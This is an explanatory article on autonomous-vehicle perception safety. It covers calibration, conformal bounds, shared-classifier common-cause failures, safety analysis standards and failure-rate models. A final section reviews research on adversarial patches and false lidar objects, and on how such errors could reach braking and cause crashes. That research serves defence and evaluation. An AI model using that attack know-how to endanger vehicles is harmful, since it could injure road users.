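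| Predictor | Driving score, 3 s | Driving score, 8 s | ECE, 3 s | ECE, 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The ranges are standard errors, and the ECE measures calibration of the predicted positions, not the class labels. Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU's better-calibrated uncertainty led to better driving, especially with the longer forecasts.

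### Does the experiment support that conclusion?

If the two sets of runs are independent, the gap of 0.24 at eight seconds is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap at three seconds could easily be chance. But both gaps are weak evidence for passing class uncertainty downstream, because nuPlan contains none and HAICU ran without the class probabilities it had been trained to use on another dataset.

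At eight seconds, the constant-velocity baseline scored 0.72, so most of the difference between HAICU and Trajectron++ comes from Trajectron++ doing worse than a very simple rule. HAICU beat the baseline by only 0.07, little more than one standard error. In a separate test with its normal settings, apparently also with eight-second forecasts, HAICU scored 0.73 instead of 0.79, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

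HAICU was also not consistently better calibrated than Trajectron++. Its ECE was slightly worse at three seconds and equal at eight. Shah and colleagues rely more on negative log-likelihood, which penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to what happened. HAICU does better on this measure, scoring 1.95 against 3.29 for Trajectron++ at eight seconds (lower is better). But the constant-velocity predictor scored 1,720 and still led to better driving than Trajectron++.

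HAICU may have done better because its forecasts were narrower and left the planner more room. At eight seconds, the car had completed 68 per cent of the human driver's progress along the route with HAICU and 43 per cent with Trajectron++. Shrinking the uncertainty of Trajectron++ barely improved its driving score, but the researchers never reduced its covariances (the squared spread of the forecasts) below a quarter of their original size. Based on their figures for average spread, matching HAICU would have required reducing them to less than a sixth. Narrower forecasts don't easily explain why the car also kept a longer time to collision with HAICU.

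A more direct test would run the same predictor twice on data with live class probabilities, once with all the probabilities and once with only the top label. Shah and colleagues say they would first need to add a perception system to nuPlan to provide those probabilities.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set an error bound that will hold for a chosen share of new cases, so engineers don't have to trust the model's own scores. Suppose they measure a detector's position error for 99 pedestrians and want a bound that holds 95 per cent of the time. They take the 95th smallest error, because $(99+1) \times 0.95 = 95$. If that error is 0.8 metres, the planner adds 0.8 metres to its safety margin around every pedestrian.

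The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the next pedestrian is like the other 99, the detector's error on that pedestrian is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds however bad the detector is, but a bad detector gets a wider bound.

The argument holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Successive frames from one drive are not exchangeable, and neither are frames from a foggy evening and held-out data if most of the held-out data came from clear days. The 95 per cent is also an average over all pedestrians, so the guarantee could be met even if the bound failed for every wheelchair user, as long as wheelchair users are rare enough.

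Taylor and colleagues apply a related method, conformal risk control, to the detection threshold. To keep the expected share of missed objects at or below $\alpha$, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average share missed in $n$ calibration images. With 128 images and a limit of 20 per cent, the detector may miss no more than 19.4 per cent during calibration. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1 per cent of objects in fog, and exceeded the limit in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the misses between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent. But the car then has to know what the weather is, and the camera-based weather classifiers that the researchers tried could not reliably pick out fog. A wrong weather label would give the car the wrong threshold.

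Researchers have also applied conformal methods to planning. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) sets a bound on how much space the chosen path will actually leave around other objects. It treats a whole driving session as one case and uses the worst error in that session, so errors within a session can be correlated in any way as long as the sessions are exchangeable. This is a good answer to the problem of correlated frames, but the nuPlan experiment did not test it because it used only one planning decision from each session.

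*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) acknowledges that real deployments rarely preserve exchangeability. When a statistical test detects a change, its method stops using the held-out data and adjusts the bound as new errors come in. This keeps the failure rate close to the target over time, but only on average. A 5 per cent failure rate over an hour amounts to three minutes of failures, which could be scattered frames or a few long runs.

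Conformal bounds can also be too wide to be useful, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Perception errors change with the state of the system, for example with the distance to an object, so a single bound for all states has to be wide enough for the states with the largest errors. Separate bounds for different states can be tighter, but each needs enough data of its own.

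### Limiting authority at any score

Calibration and conformal bounds both depend on held-out data that resemble the current drive, and the car may have no reliable way to tell when the data don't. This is the main reason to limit how much control a single score has, even a score of 0.99. In the earlier braking example, a false command lasting one second slowed the car by 5 m/s. If a single detector can command no more than 2 m/s² of braking, the same error slows the car by only 2 m/s, whatever the score.

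Beemelmanns and colleagues build a small limit of this kind into their correction method. An object's unfamiliarity can affect the correction only within fixed bounds, so that one extreme value can't change the score too much.

When the pedestrian is real, the cap lengthens the stopping distance. From 30 mph, a car needs about 45 metres to stop at 2 m/s² and 11 metres at 8 m/s², not counting reaction time. A fixed cap would therefore cause some of the collisions that braking is meant to prevent. It makes more sense to let the score trigger gentle braking on its own, and to require supporting evidence from another source, such as radar or the occupancy grid, before the car brakes hard.

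The expected-cost rule also favours a graded response. Suppose slowing gently is a fiftieth as bad as a false hard stop and prevents half the harm from a real hazard, with $M = 1000F$ as before. Gentle slowing is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.00004, so in practice the vehicle would slow down wherever a hazard is remotely plausible. The threshold for hard braking doubles to about 0.002, because gentle slowing already prevents half the harm.

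A high score can also be dangerous when it keeps the car from braking. If the detector labels an object "plastic bag" or "parked vehicle" with a score of 0.99, the planner may ignore something it would otherwise slow down for. A cap on braking doesn't prevent this error. The equivalent limit is a rule that no class score, however high, can remove an object from the planner's list while other sensor data show something solid in the car's path.

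## How do safety engineers find dangerous coupling?

Safety engineers look for single outputs that feed several parts of a system, especially parts that are supposed to check one another. If every component that might correct a mistaken score uses that same score, limiting how much braking the score can trigger gives little protection.

A small invented example shows what safety engineers' methods find and miss. A car's emergency braking system has one front camera and one classifier. The planner uses the classifier's labels to decide when to brake. A runtime monitor, a separate program that can override the planner, uses the same labels. The monitor brakes hard if something labelled as a person, cyclist or vehicle is within stopping distance and the planner hasn't reacted. Then a person steps into the road carrying a large sheet of cardboard, and the classifier labels the person "litter".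 The planner doesn't brake, and neither does the monitor, because "litter" isn't one of the labels it brakes for.

### What a shared classifier does to the odds

Suppose the planner and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an emergency in which the car needs to brake. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$, or one in a million.

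Now let $p$ be the failure probability of each channel and $\beta$ the share of those failures that come from the classifier. Reliability engineers call $\beta$ the beta factor. The chance that both channels fail is roughly

$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

The first term covers wrong labels, which cause the planner and the monitor to fail together. The second covers cases where the two happen to fail at the same time for separate reasons.

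| Share of failures from the classifier | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 90% | 900 |

If the monitor shares 90 per cent of its failures with the system it checks, it adds little. The car fails to brake on 900 of every million demands, compared with 1,000 without a monitor. Even if they share only 1 per cent, joint failure is 11 times as likely as it would be if the two failed independently.

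### Fault trees and failure-mode analysis

In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. For the emergency brake, the accident requires the planner and the monitor both to fail. Let $C$ be a wrong label, $P$ a fault in the planner itself and $M$ a fault in the monitor. Each channel fails if it has its own fault or receives a wrong label, so the accident happens when

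$$(C \lor P) \land (C \lor M) = C \lor (P \land M)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of events that are enough to cause the accident. One of them is $C$ alone, so the tree exposes the shared classifier as a single point of failure.

But the tree does this only if the engineer knows that both channels use the same classifier. If one engineer draws "wrong label reaches the planner" and another draws "wrong label reaches the monitor" as separate events, every cut set contains at least two events and the risk looks tiny. Chan's *Safety Evaluation of Vehicle Following Operations by Fault Tree and Sensitivity Analysis* reports on a Californian project that was already using commercial software to generate cut sets for automated vehicles in the late 1990s.

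In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects forward. The classifier might produce no labels, late labels or wrong labels. For a wrong label, the engineer records that the planner doesn't brake, and may then list the monitor as the safeguard. This is a mistake because the monitor uses the same labels, but the engineer will notice only after checking where the monitor gets them. FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it is poorly suited to finding combinations such as a planner fault and a monitor fault.

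The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that these traditional methods work only if components operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole system, and have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. This claim is too strong for fault trees, since the algebra above handles a shared event correctly once someone has identified it. The objection about feedback is stronger, because an ordinary fault tree doesn't represent a label that changes halfway through braking, or a swerve that hides a pedestrian from the camera.

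### Dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires a separate search for shared causes. According to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, failures are dependent if the probability of their occurring together or in succession is not the product of their separate probabilities. These include cascading and common-cause failures. Dependent failure analysis aims to find single events or causes that could defeat the independence a design relies on.

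Engineers look for initiators, the root causes that make several elements fail, and coupling factors, the links through which those causes act. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* lists a design's structure and the timing between its blocks among the coupling factors. For the emergency brake, initiators include a cracked lens, a dip in the power supply and a fault in the classifier. The coupling factor is the shared label, which carries their effects to both channels.

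Under the standard, freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between elements can violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires the absence of common-cause failures. If a bug in the planner could overwrite the monitor's memory, the planner would interfere with the monitor. Memory protection can prevent that, but both programs would still read the same wrong label, so they would not be independent.

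The difference matters in practice. ISO 26262 ranks safety requirements from A, the least strict, to D. Designers may split a strict requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower rating, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. The planner and monitor in this example would not qualify.

Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source car software project, treats a shared library as a shared resource only if a feature and its own safety mechanism both use it. The same rule would flag the classifier, because it serves both the planner and the planner's monitor. However, the page treats a safety-rated message as trustworthy in the sense that it is not corrupted, repeated, lost, delayed, disguised or misaddressed. A message carrying the label "litter" can meet all of these conditions even when the label is wrong.

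This reflects the scope of the standard, which ISO describes as covering hazards from malfunctioning behaviour but not nominal performance. An engineer might respond to the analysis by running a second copy of the classifier on another chip, which protects the car if one chip breaks. But both copies would label the person "litter". Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures, because both elements would behave in the same faulty way.

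### ISO 21448 and errors without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with functional insufficiencies, such as a classifier that has learned too little about people carrying large objects. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. For the emergency brake, one such condition might be a person at dusk carrying a flat object that hides their head and arms.

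The team then estimates the risk, changes the design or restricts where the function may operate, and tests again. Under the standard, the team also searches for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified, which is much harder than testing the known ones.

With this approach, engineers can find the wrong label that dependent failure analysis may miss, but they may correct the label and leave the coupling in place. If the team retrains the classifier on a thousand images of people carrying cardboard, the emergency brake will work for the next person carrying cardboard, but someone carrying an inflatable boat could still make both channels fail.

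### STPA and unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Identify the scenarios in which those actions could occur.

For the emergency brake, the loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is that the car fails to keep a safe distance from people and vehicles. The control structure is a diagram of the commands and feedback between parts of the system. VTT, a Finnish research institute, describes it as a set of connected control loops. Here the planner and monitor send commands down to the brakes, and the camera sends information back up through the classifier.

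Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The monitor's command to brake hard could go wrong in all four:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the monitor |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The monitor does not brake for the person labelled "litter" |
| Given when unsafe | It brakes for a shadow while another car is close behind |
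| Too early or too late | It waits for more frames and brakes when the car can no longer stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The label changes from "person" to "litter" after half a second of braking, and the monitor releases the brakes |

In the last case, a car that starts braking from 14 m/s at 8 m/s² is still moving at 10 m/s when the brakes release. A fault tree with the single event "monitor fails to brake" would miss this failure because the monitor did brake.

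In the fourth step, engineers ask why each unsafe action might happen. A controller chooses its commands using a process model, a stored picture of the thing it controls, and Thomas points out that accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. The monitor fails to brake because its process model contains no person. Even if no component has broken, an engineer can trace the feedback upwards to the classifier, and from there to the planner, whose process model has the same gap.

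STPA also leads engineers to ask what happens if the planner accelerates while the monitor brakes. Uber and Volvo faced a similar conflict over braking commands in the Tempe car. But the result depends on how engineers draw the diagram. If they give each controller a separate "perception" box, the diagram won't show that the controllers share a classifier. STPA also doesn't estimate how often each scenario will occur, so a team may end up with a long list and little guidance on what to fix first.

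Teams can combine the methods. In a study of an automated lane-centring system, NHTSA (2018) followed the concept phase of ISO 26262 and applied STPA, HAZOP (which examines deviations from intended behaviour), and a form of FMEA. It identified five vehicle-level safety goals.

### Data coupling and control coupling in aircraft software

Aviation uses a more literal check for links between pieces of code. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers of the more critical programs to show that their tests exercised the data coupling and control coupling between components. The standard does not apply to cars, but engineers can use the same analysis on the emergency brake.

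Data coupling means that a component depends on data it doesn't exclusively control. To find it, an engineer lists everything each program reads and traces each item to its source. The list shows that the planner and the monitor both read the classifier's labels, even if the design documents describe them as independent.

Control coupling means that one component influences the execution of another. Suppose the monitor runs each time the classifier publishes new labels. If the classifier freezes, the monitor stops running too, so it can't report that the labels have stopped. Engineers could find this flaw by halting the classifier during a test, and fix it by running the monitor from its own timer.

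In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a case of unintended data coupling in Autoware. Its planner was reading the raw lidar points as well as the finished list of objects. Although the object list was correct, the planner treated an uphill ramp as an obstacle, and the car got stuck in front of it. A second source of data can protect a planner from a missed object, but here the raw points bypassed the filters that would have removed the false obstacle.

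Coupling tests don't show whether the data are correct. The emergency brake could pass all of them, with each label going where the designers intended, and the vehicle could still hit the person with the cardboard because the label was wrong.

### From perception errors to collision rates

None of these methods produces a collision rate for the whole car by itself. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, offered a simple way to estimate one (MTBF stands for mean time between failures). For each type of perception error, they multiply its rate $\lambda_p$ by the probability $p_S$ that the car is in a situation where the error would cause a collision:

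$$\lambda = \lambda_p \times p_S, \qquad \text{MTBF} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Safety engineers count only errors that would change the car's safety decision. They therefore count a wrong label that misleads both the planner and the monitor as one error, which is the right way to count it for the emergency brake.

Oboril and colleagues used recordings of German motorway traffic to estimate that about 19.9 per cent of severe misses would occur in a dangerous situation. To stay within one severe collision per million hours, a car could therefore make at most one severe miss every 200,000 hours. Human drivers on those roads have a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours.

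The paper then tests an academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of driving data from Lyft. The detector had a severe miss in 17 frames. The paper reports this rate as 12.1 errors per second, but its own numbers give 12.1 per hour. The resulting estimate is one severe collision every 25 minutes.

That estimate is not a forecast for a real robotaxi. Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit, and they expected a production system with several sensors to do much better. The 17 frames also came from only three separate misses, but the model treats each frame as a new situation. Counting the three events instead would lengthen the estimated time between collisions to 2.3 hours. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and planned to add the duration of errors to the model.

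The model also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful, since spray from a lorry can blind a sensor just when the lorry is close. But even if every severe miss happened in a dangerous situation, the probability of a miss coinciding with danger would rise from 0.199 to 1, so there would be only five times as many collisions. By contrast, assuming that the planner and the monitor fail independently could make joint failure look 900 times rarer than it is.

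### The 2025 model of intersections

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on the 2022 version, developed a more detailed model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. The simulated car switches at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often it changes state.

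Accidents can happen only in the braking states. In these states, the car may detect the hazard at once or overlook it at first. In fast driving away from intersections, an overlooked hazard stays unnoticed for 0.8 seconds on average. Even after detecting the hazard, the car can crash because its driving policy fails. Popov and colleagues include both the planner and any safety monitor in the policy.

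They calculated the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving, slightly more than a year without a break:

| Assumption | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000; perfect policy | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perfect perception; policy failure rate of $10^{-5}$ | 1.2% | Slightly over 2% |

The total chance of an accident exceeds 3 per cent when the policy failure rate is $10^{-5}$, and is well below 1 per cent when it is $10^{-6}$. When the researchers combined both kinds of failure, the result depended largely on how often the policy failed when detection was correct and timely. They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. They describe its accident probabilities as two orders of magnitude higher than the worst perception case, but their figures show them to be about 12 to 17 times as high.

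Even that comparison is unreliable, because the policy figure is a rate over time and the perception figure is a probability per hazard. The model also implies that remarkably few overlooked hazards lead to crashes. At its rates, the car starts to brake more than 400 times an hour in fast driving between intersections. Even if the overall average were 100 times an hour, the car would meet 910,000 hazards in 9,100 hours and overlook 910 of them. With a total accident probability of 0.22 per cent, only about one overlooked hazard in 400,000 would end in a crash.

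For the emergency brake, this is far too optimistic. The perception tests rest on the assumption that the car eventually detects every hazard and cannot crash before it does. That assumption fails when the classifier labels a person "litter" until impact. Popov and colleagues did let the policy fail more often after a late detection, but the highest failure rate they tried was $10^{-3}$. If that is a rate per hour, like the transition rates in the model, the chance of failure over a few seconds is about one in a million. But with a shared classifier, the monitor is almost certain to fail whenever the label is wrong.

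A 3 per cent accident risk may also not be as bad as the paper suggests. Over 9,100 hours, it is about $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ accidents per hour, roughly a third of the $10^{-5}$ that the paper associates with average German drivers. This comparison somewhat favours the simulated car, because the model leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid. The model is probably most useful for the purpose its developers emphasise, showing early in a design which failure rates deserve the most attention.

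### Tracing a failure back to its cause

After a failure, developers need to know which module to repair. Errors spread downstream, so several modules may have wrong outputs even if only one is at fault. Wang and colleagues separate causes from consequences by changing one output at a time and rerunning the same scene.

Interventional root cause analysis, a method from 2025, starts with a graph of the perception modules and the links between them. It compares each module's output with the true scene and marks faults as missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes or wrong measurements, such as position. It then replaces a suspect module's output with the correct data. If the final result is still wrong, that module was not the whole cause.

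Testing every combination would take too long, so the method begins where branches of the graph merge. Suppose a camera branch and a lidar branch feed a fusion module. The software corrects the camera branch and reruns the scene. If the fused output becomes correct, the software drops the lidar branch and searches the camera branch by correcting half of the remaining modules at a time. For real faults, the search took an average of three interventions and less than five minutes.

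Wang and colleagues tested the method on faults that developers had reported in Autoware and on faults they injected themselves. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the faulty modules, along with the best result from three older methods:

| Test | New method | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 95.4% | 75.0% |
| One injected fault | 96.7% | 94.2% |
| Several injected faults | 88.6% | 63.6% |

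The advantage is large when several modules are at fault and small when only one is. The headline score for real faults is also lenient. A failure may have several correct explanations, each involving a different chain of modules, and the researchers compared the answer with whichever explanation it matched best. For the pipeline that combines cameras and lidar, this gave a score of 97.5 per cent, but averaging over all the correct explanations gave 65.4 per cent. The lenient score is reasonable if the aim is to repair one failure, but the lower score is more relevant to a team that wants to find every weakness.

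The real Autoware faults in the scored tests all ended in missed objects, but Wang and colleagues also injected wrong labels into the tracker, where the method scored 96.6 per cent. On Apollo, another open-source driving stack, the method traced a car labelled "unknown" to a filter that had changed the detector's label.

In the emergency brake example, an engineer could replace "litter" with "person" at the classifier's output, see the car stop, and identify the classifier as the cause. But suppose the planner and monitor had separate classifiers and both made the same mistake. Correcting either label would prevent the crash, because neither error is enough to cause it alone. Wang and colleagues exclude failures that need several faults together and say they found none in the Autoware reports, but these are the failures that remain in a car with a working monitor.

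The method also needs the correct output for every module it tests. A simulator can supply these outputs, but for a drive on a real road someone has to reconstruct them from recordings. The method also needs a failure to start from, so it cannot replace the search for coupling before the car drives.

### Can a failure rate describe a component that works as designed?

Leveson and Thomas argue that the emphasis on failure rates is misplaced, because many accidents in software-heavy systems come from interactions between components that have met all their requirements. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, for example, the movement produced false signals of a touchdown. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

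Thomas (2018) gives a similar account of a Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software checked for signs that the aircraft was on the ground, including 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing gear strut. In a crosswind on a wet runway, the aircraft did not meet the conditions at first, which delayed the thrust reversers by nine seconds. Two people died. The software did what its designers specified, so a calculation based on component failures would have given this cause a probability of zero.

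Leveson and Thomas add that only random failures can be assigned a probability, and that software and human failures are not random. ISO 26262 is partly consistent with this view. According to Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a vendor's guide, analysis under the standard does not address the probability of systematic failures.

The rate models avoid part of this objection by defining failure differently. Popov and colleagues count any overlooked hazard as a perception failure, even if every line of code works as intended. Deterministic software can therefore have a failure rate, because the situations it encounters vary. If one pedestrian in 10,000 carries a large flat object and the classifier mislabels half of them, it fails once in 20,000 encounters. That rate is meaningful, but it depends on the street as well as the classifier. Outside a furniture shop, where one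 person in 1,000 might carry such an object, the same classifier would fail ten times as often.

Analysts cannot use the models to count a problem that nobody has recognised. Before the Tempe crash, an analyst could have measured how often Uber's software mislabelled pedestrians, but those figures would not have included the one-second delay before braking, because the delay was a deliberate rule. The analyst could have counted it as a failure of the driving policy only after realising that it was dangerous.

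Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. This claim needs some caution because they helped develop the method, and their handbook cites workshop presentations as evidence without giving figures. The extra scenarios are also useful only if they include dangerous ones that the team would otherwise have missed.

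Engineers who find the shared classifier through STPA still have to choose a remedy, and even rough failure rates help them do so. Suppose they replace the monitor's camera input with a crude radar that misses one hazard in 100, ten times as many as the old monitor missed. If the new monitor's failures are independent of the planner's, both channels fail together on only ten of every million demands, instead of 900.

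## Can an attacker turn a false detection into a crash?

A classifier that mislabels one pedestrian in 20,000 by accident may fail on every input designed to mislead it. Such an input, called an adversarial example, can be a printed patch for a camera or an oddly shaped object for a lidar. Attackers can choose where and when to use one, so the accidental failure rate is a poor guide to the risk of an attack.

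An error caused by an attacker, like an accidental one, causes harm only if it gets through sensor fusion (the merging of camera, lidar and radar data), tracking, prediction and planning. If each of these four stages passed on half the errors it received, one in sixteen would affect braking. Even an error that gets through all four can be harmless, such as a hidden stop sign when the car is already stopping behind a queue.

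### Why a fooled detector may change nothing

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run it. They altered signs using three published attacks, filmed them on a real road, and fed the detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. By the usual measure, the most effective attack hid the sign 71.2 per cent of the time, but the car did not cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

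The tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance, which was about 15 metres at 30 mph. One attack had an average success rate of 53.1 per cent, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames.

The 71.2 per cent figure also overstates the patch's effect. It averages nine distance ranges out to 45 metres, but this detector never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. A clean sign would score 66.4 per cent by the same calculation, so the patch added only about five percentage points.

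The simulation may have understated the attacks' effect because it dropped detections at random, while a real patch may hide a sign for many frames in a row. When the researchers designed attacks around the whole driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 per cent (presumably percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused no violations).

Physical tests can also measure the wrong thing. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a printed patch stopped a small detector from finding a pedestrian for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the collision, so the car was moving at walking pace. At 30 mph, a car covers that distance in 0.3 seconds and can't stop in time even if the detector works perfectly. The test also measured the detector's output rather than a car's response. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on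 Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on physical hardware because of this gap.

### The Systematic Error Propagation Graph

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to check each step between an attack and a crash. Their Systematic Error Propagation Graph, which draws on 121 papers, is a diagram whose nodes are attacks, errors in a module's output, and physical effects such as braking or a collision. Arrows show how one node leads to the next, and an arrow may have a condition attached. The nodes also have attributes, including:

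- **Precision:** how accurately the attacker can produce a particular error.
- **Continuity:** how well the attacker can sustain it across consecutive frames.
- **Distance:** how close the false or missing object is to the car.

For a patch that hides an object from a camera, the path looks like this:

1. The camera misses the object, with high continuity.
2. If the car relies on cameras alone, the object disappears from the list that perception passes on.
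3. If the object is close, the planner chooses an unsafe path.
4. The car hits the object.

In a car that also has lidar, the path may end at the second step.

The researchers drew eight findings from their analysis:

1. Sensor fusion makes attacks on a single sensor much harder, but only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against it.
2. Precision often falls in real conditions, because of weather, light and the attacker's limited knowledge of the car.
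3. Some attacks work only if the error lasts for many consecutive frames.
4. A false or missing object usually has to be close to the car to cause hard braking or a collision.
5. Tests on simplified driving systems can give misleading results.
6. Indirect errors, such as a missed traffic sign or a slow detection, cause harm only in carefully designed scenes.
7. Tracking and prediction can amplify detection errors.
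8. Errors in the car's estimate of its own position can spread to detection, prediction and planning.

An attacker needs a close target, but a nearby object is harder to fake or hide convincingly because it fills more of the camera image and returns more lidar points.

Simplified tests can mislead about whether an attack would work on a system such as Baidu's Apollo. Some attacks slightly shift the detected position of a parked car so that a neural predictor forecasts that it will move. These attacks would fail on Apollo because it does not predict the movement of such stationary objects.

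The graph is qualitative, so it can show that a path to a collision exists but not how likely an attack is to complete it. Researchers build it by hand, and it excludes end-to-end driving models. In a pilot study, 15 security researchers each reviewed the graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated it correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53 per cent were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. These ratings suggest that the graphs match the papers, but they don't show that the attacks would work on a road.

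### How tracking and prediction amplify an error

Tracking can filter out a brief error, but a sustained one may grow. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a false lead vehicle, a vehicle ahead that doesn't exist. If it seems to be 40 metres away and moving at the car's own speed, the planner doesn't need to brake.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the false vehicle's apparent position moves half a metre closer every tenth of a second. After half a second, it has shifted by 2.5 metres, so the tracker calculates a closing speed of 5 m/s. The predictor then projects that the gap will shrink by another 15 metres over the next three seconds. The car may brake hard, even though the false vehicle never appeared close by.

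This would avoid the difficulty of faking a nearby object, but the attacker would have to control the apparent movement over many frames. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks need high precision and continuity.

A wrong label can have a similar effect. In a proof of concept on recorded driving data, the researchers changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker treated it as a new object and discarded the original track after half a second. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system had no forecast for that car. In Tempe, Uber's software lost Herzberg's tracking history in much the same way.

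The researchers inserted the wrong label themselves, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could produce it on a road. The result also depends on the tracker and predictor. In another demonstration, they introduced an error of less than a metre in the car's own position, and the software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models from leading US brands against three published methods of hiding signs and found much less consistent effects.

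The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign type, attack method and the public detector used to design the attack. The attack failed in every run for 28 combinations and worked in all three runs for the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original researchers' tests on unfamiliar academic models. The method with the best original result, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

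The tests took place on sunny afternoons in a rooftop car park, at 5 mph, and measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked. Three runs are also too few to rule out a moderately effective attack, since an attack that works 40 per cent of the time would fail all three runs more than a fifth of the time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They seem too confident, because the figure includes all sales by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

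Three of the four cars also kept detected signs in memory. A car that had detected a sign for as little as one second still had it in memory after the researchers hid the sign for a minute, and cleared it only after passing the sign's location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while a false sign has to be detected only once for the error to last until the car has passed.

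If an attack has a probability $q$ of working at each of $n$ independent moments, then

$$P(\text{hidden sign}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, the attacker has about a 3 per cent chance of hiding a sign and a 97 per cent chance of creating a false one. The real difference may be smaller, because successive frames are rarely independent.

The results offer little support for the researchers' suggestion that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. Both successful attacks were against a car with memory, and the one car without memory resisted all six attacks. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software may matter more.

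### False lidar objects and emergency braking

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a December 2025 preprint, examines what happens once false objects reach the braking system. The researchers simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking, which was set to activate when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. They first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without errors, then repeated them with errors typical of attacks on lidar:

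| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% on a highway | Braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Distance underestimated in stop-and-go traffic | 46.2% more emergency braking |
| Object detected in some frames and not others | Repeated switching between braking and acceleration in 52.4% of runs |

In 72.6 per cent of the cases where a phantom triggered emergency braking, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Braking for only that long would remove little speed. But deceleration exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4 per cent of the false braking events, and the researchers describe the decision to brake as irreversible, so the controller may have kept braking after the phantom disappeared. The researchers warn of rear-end collisions but give no count of them.

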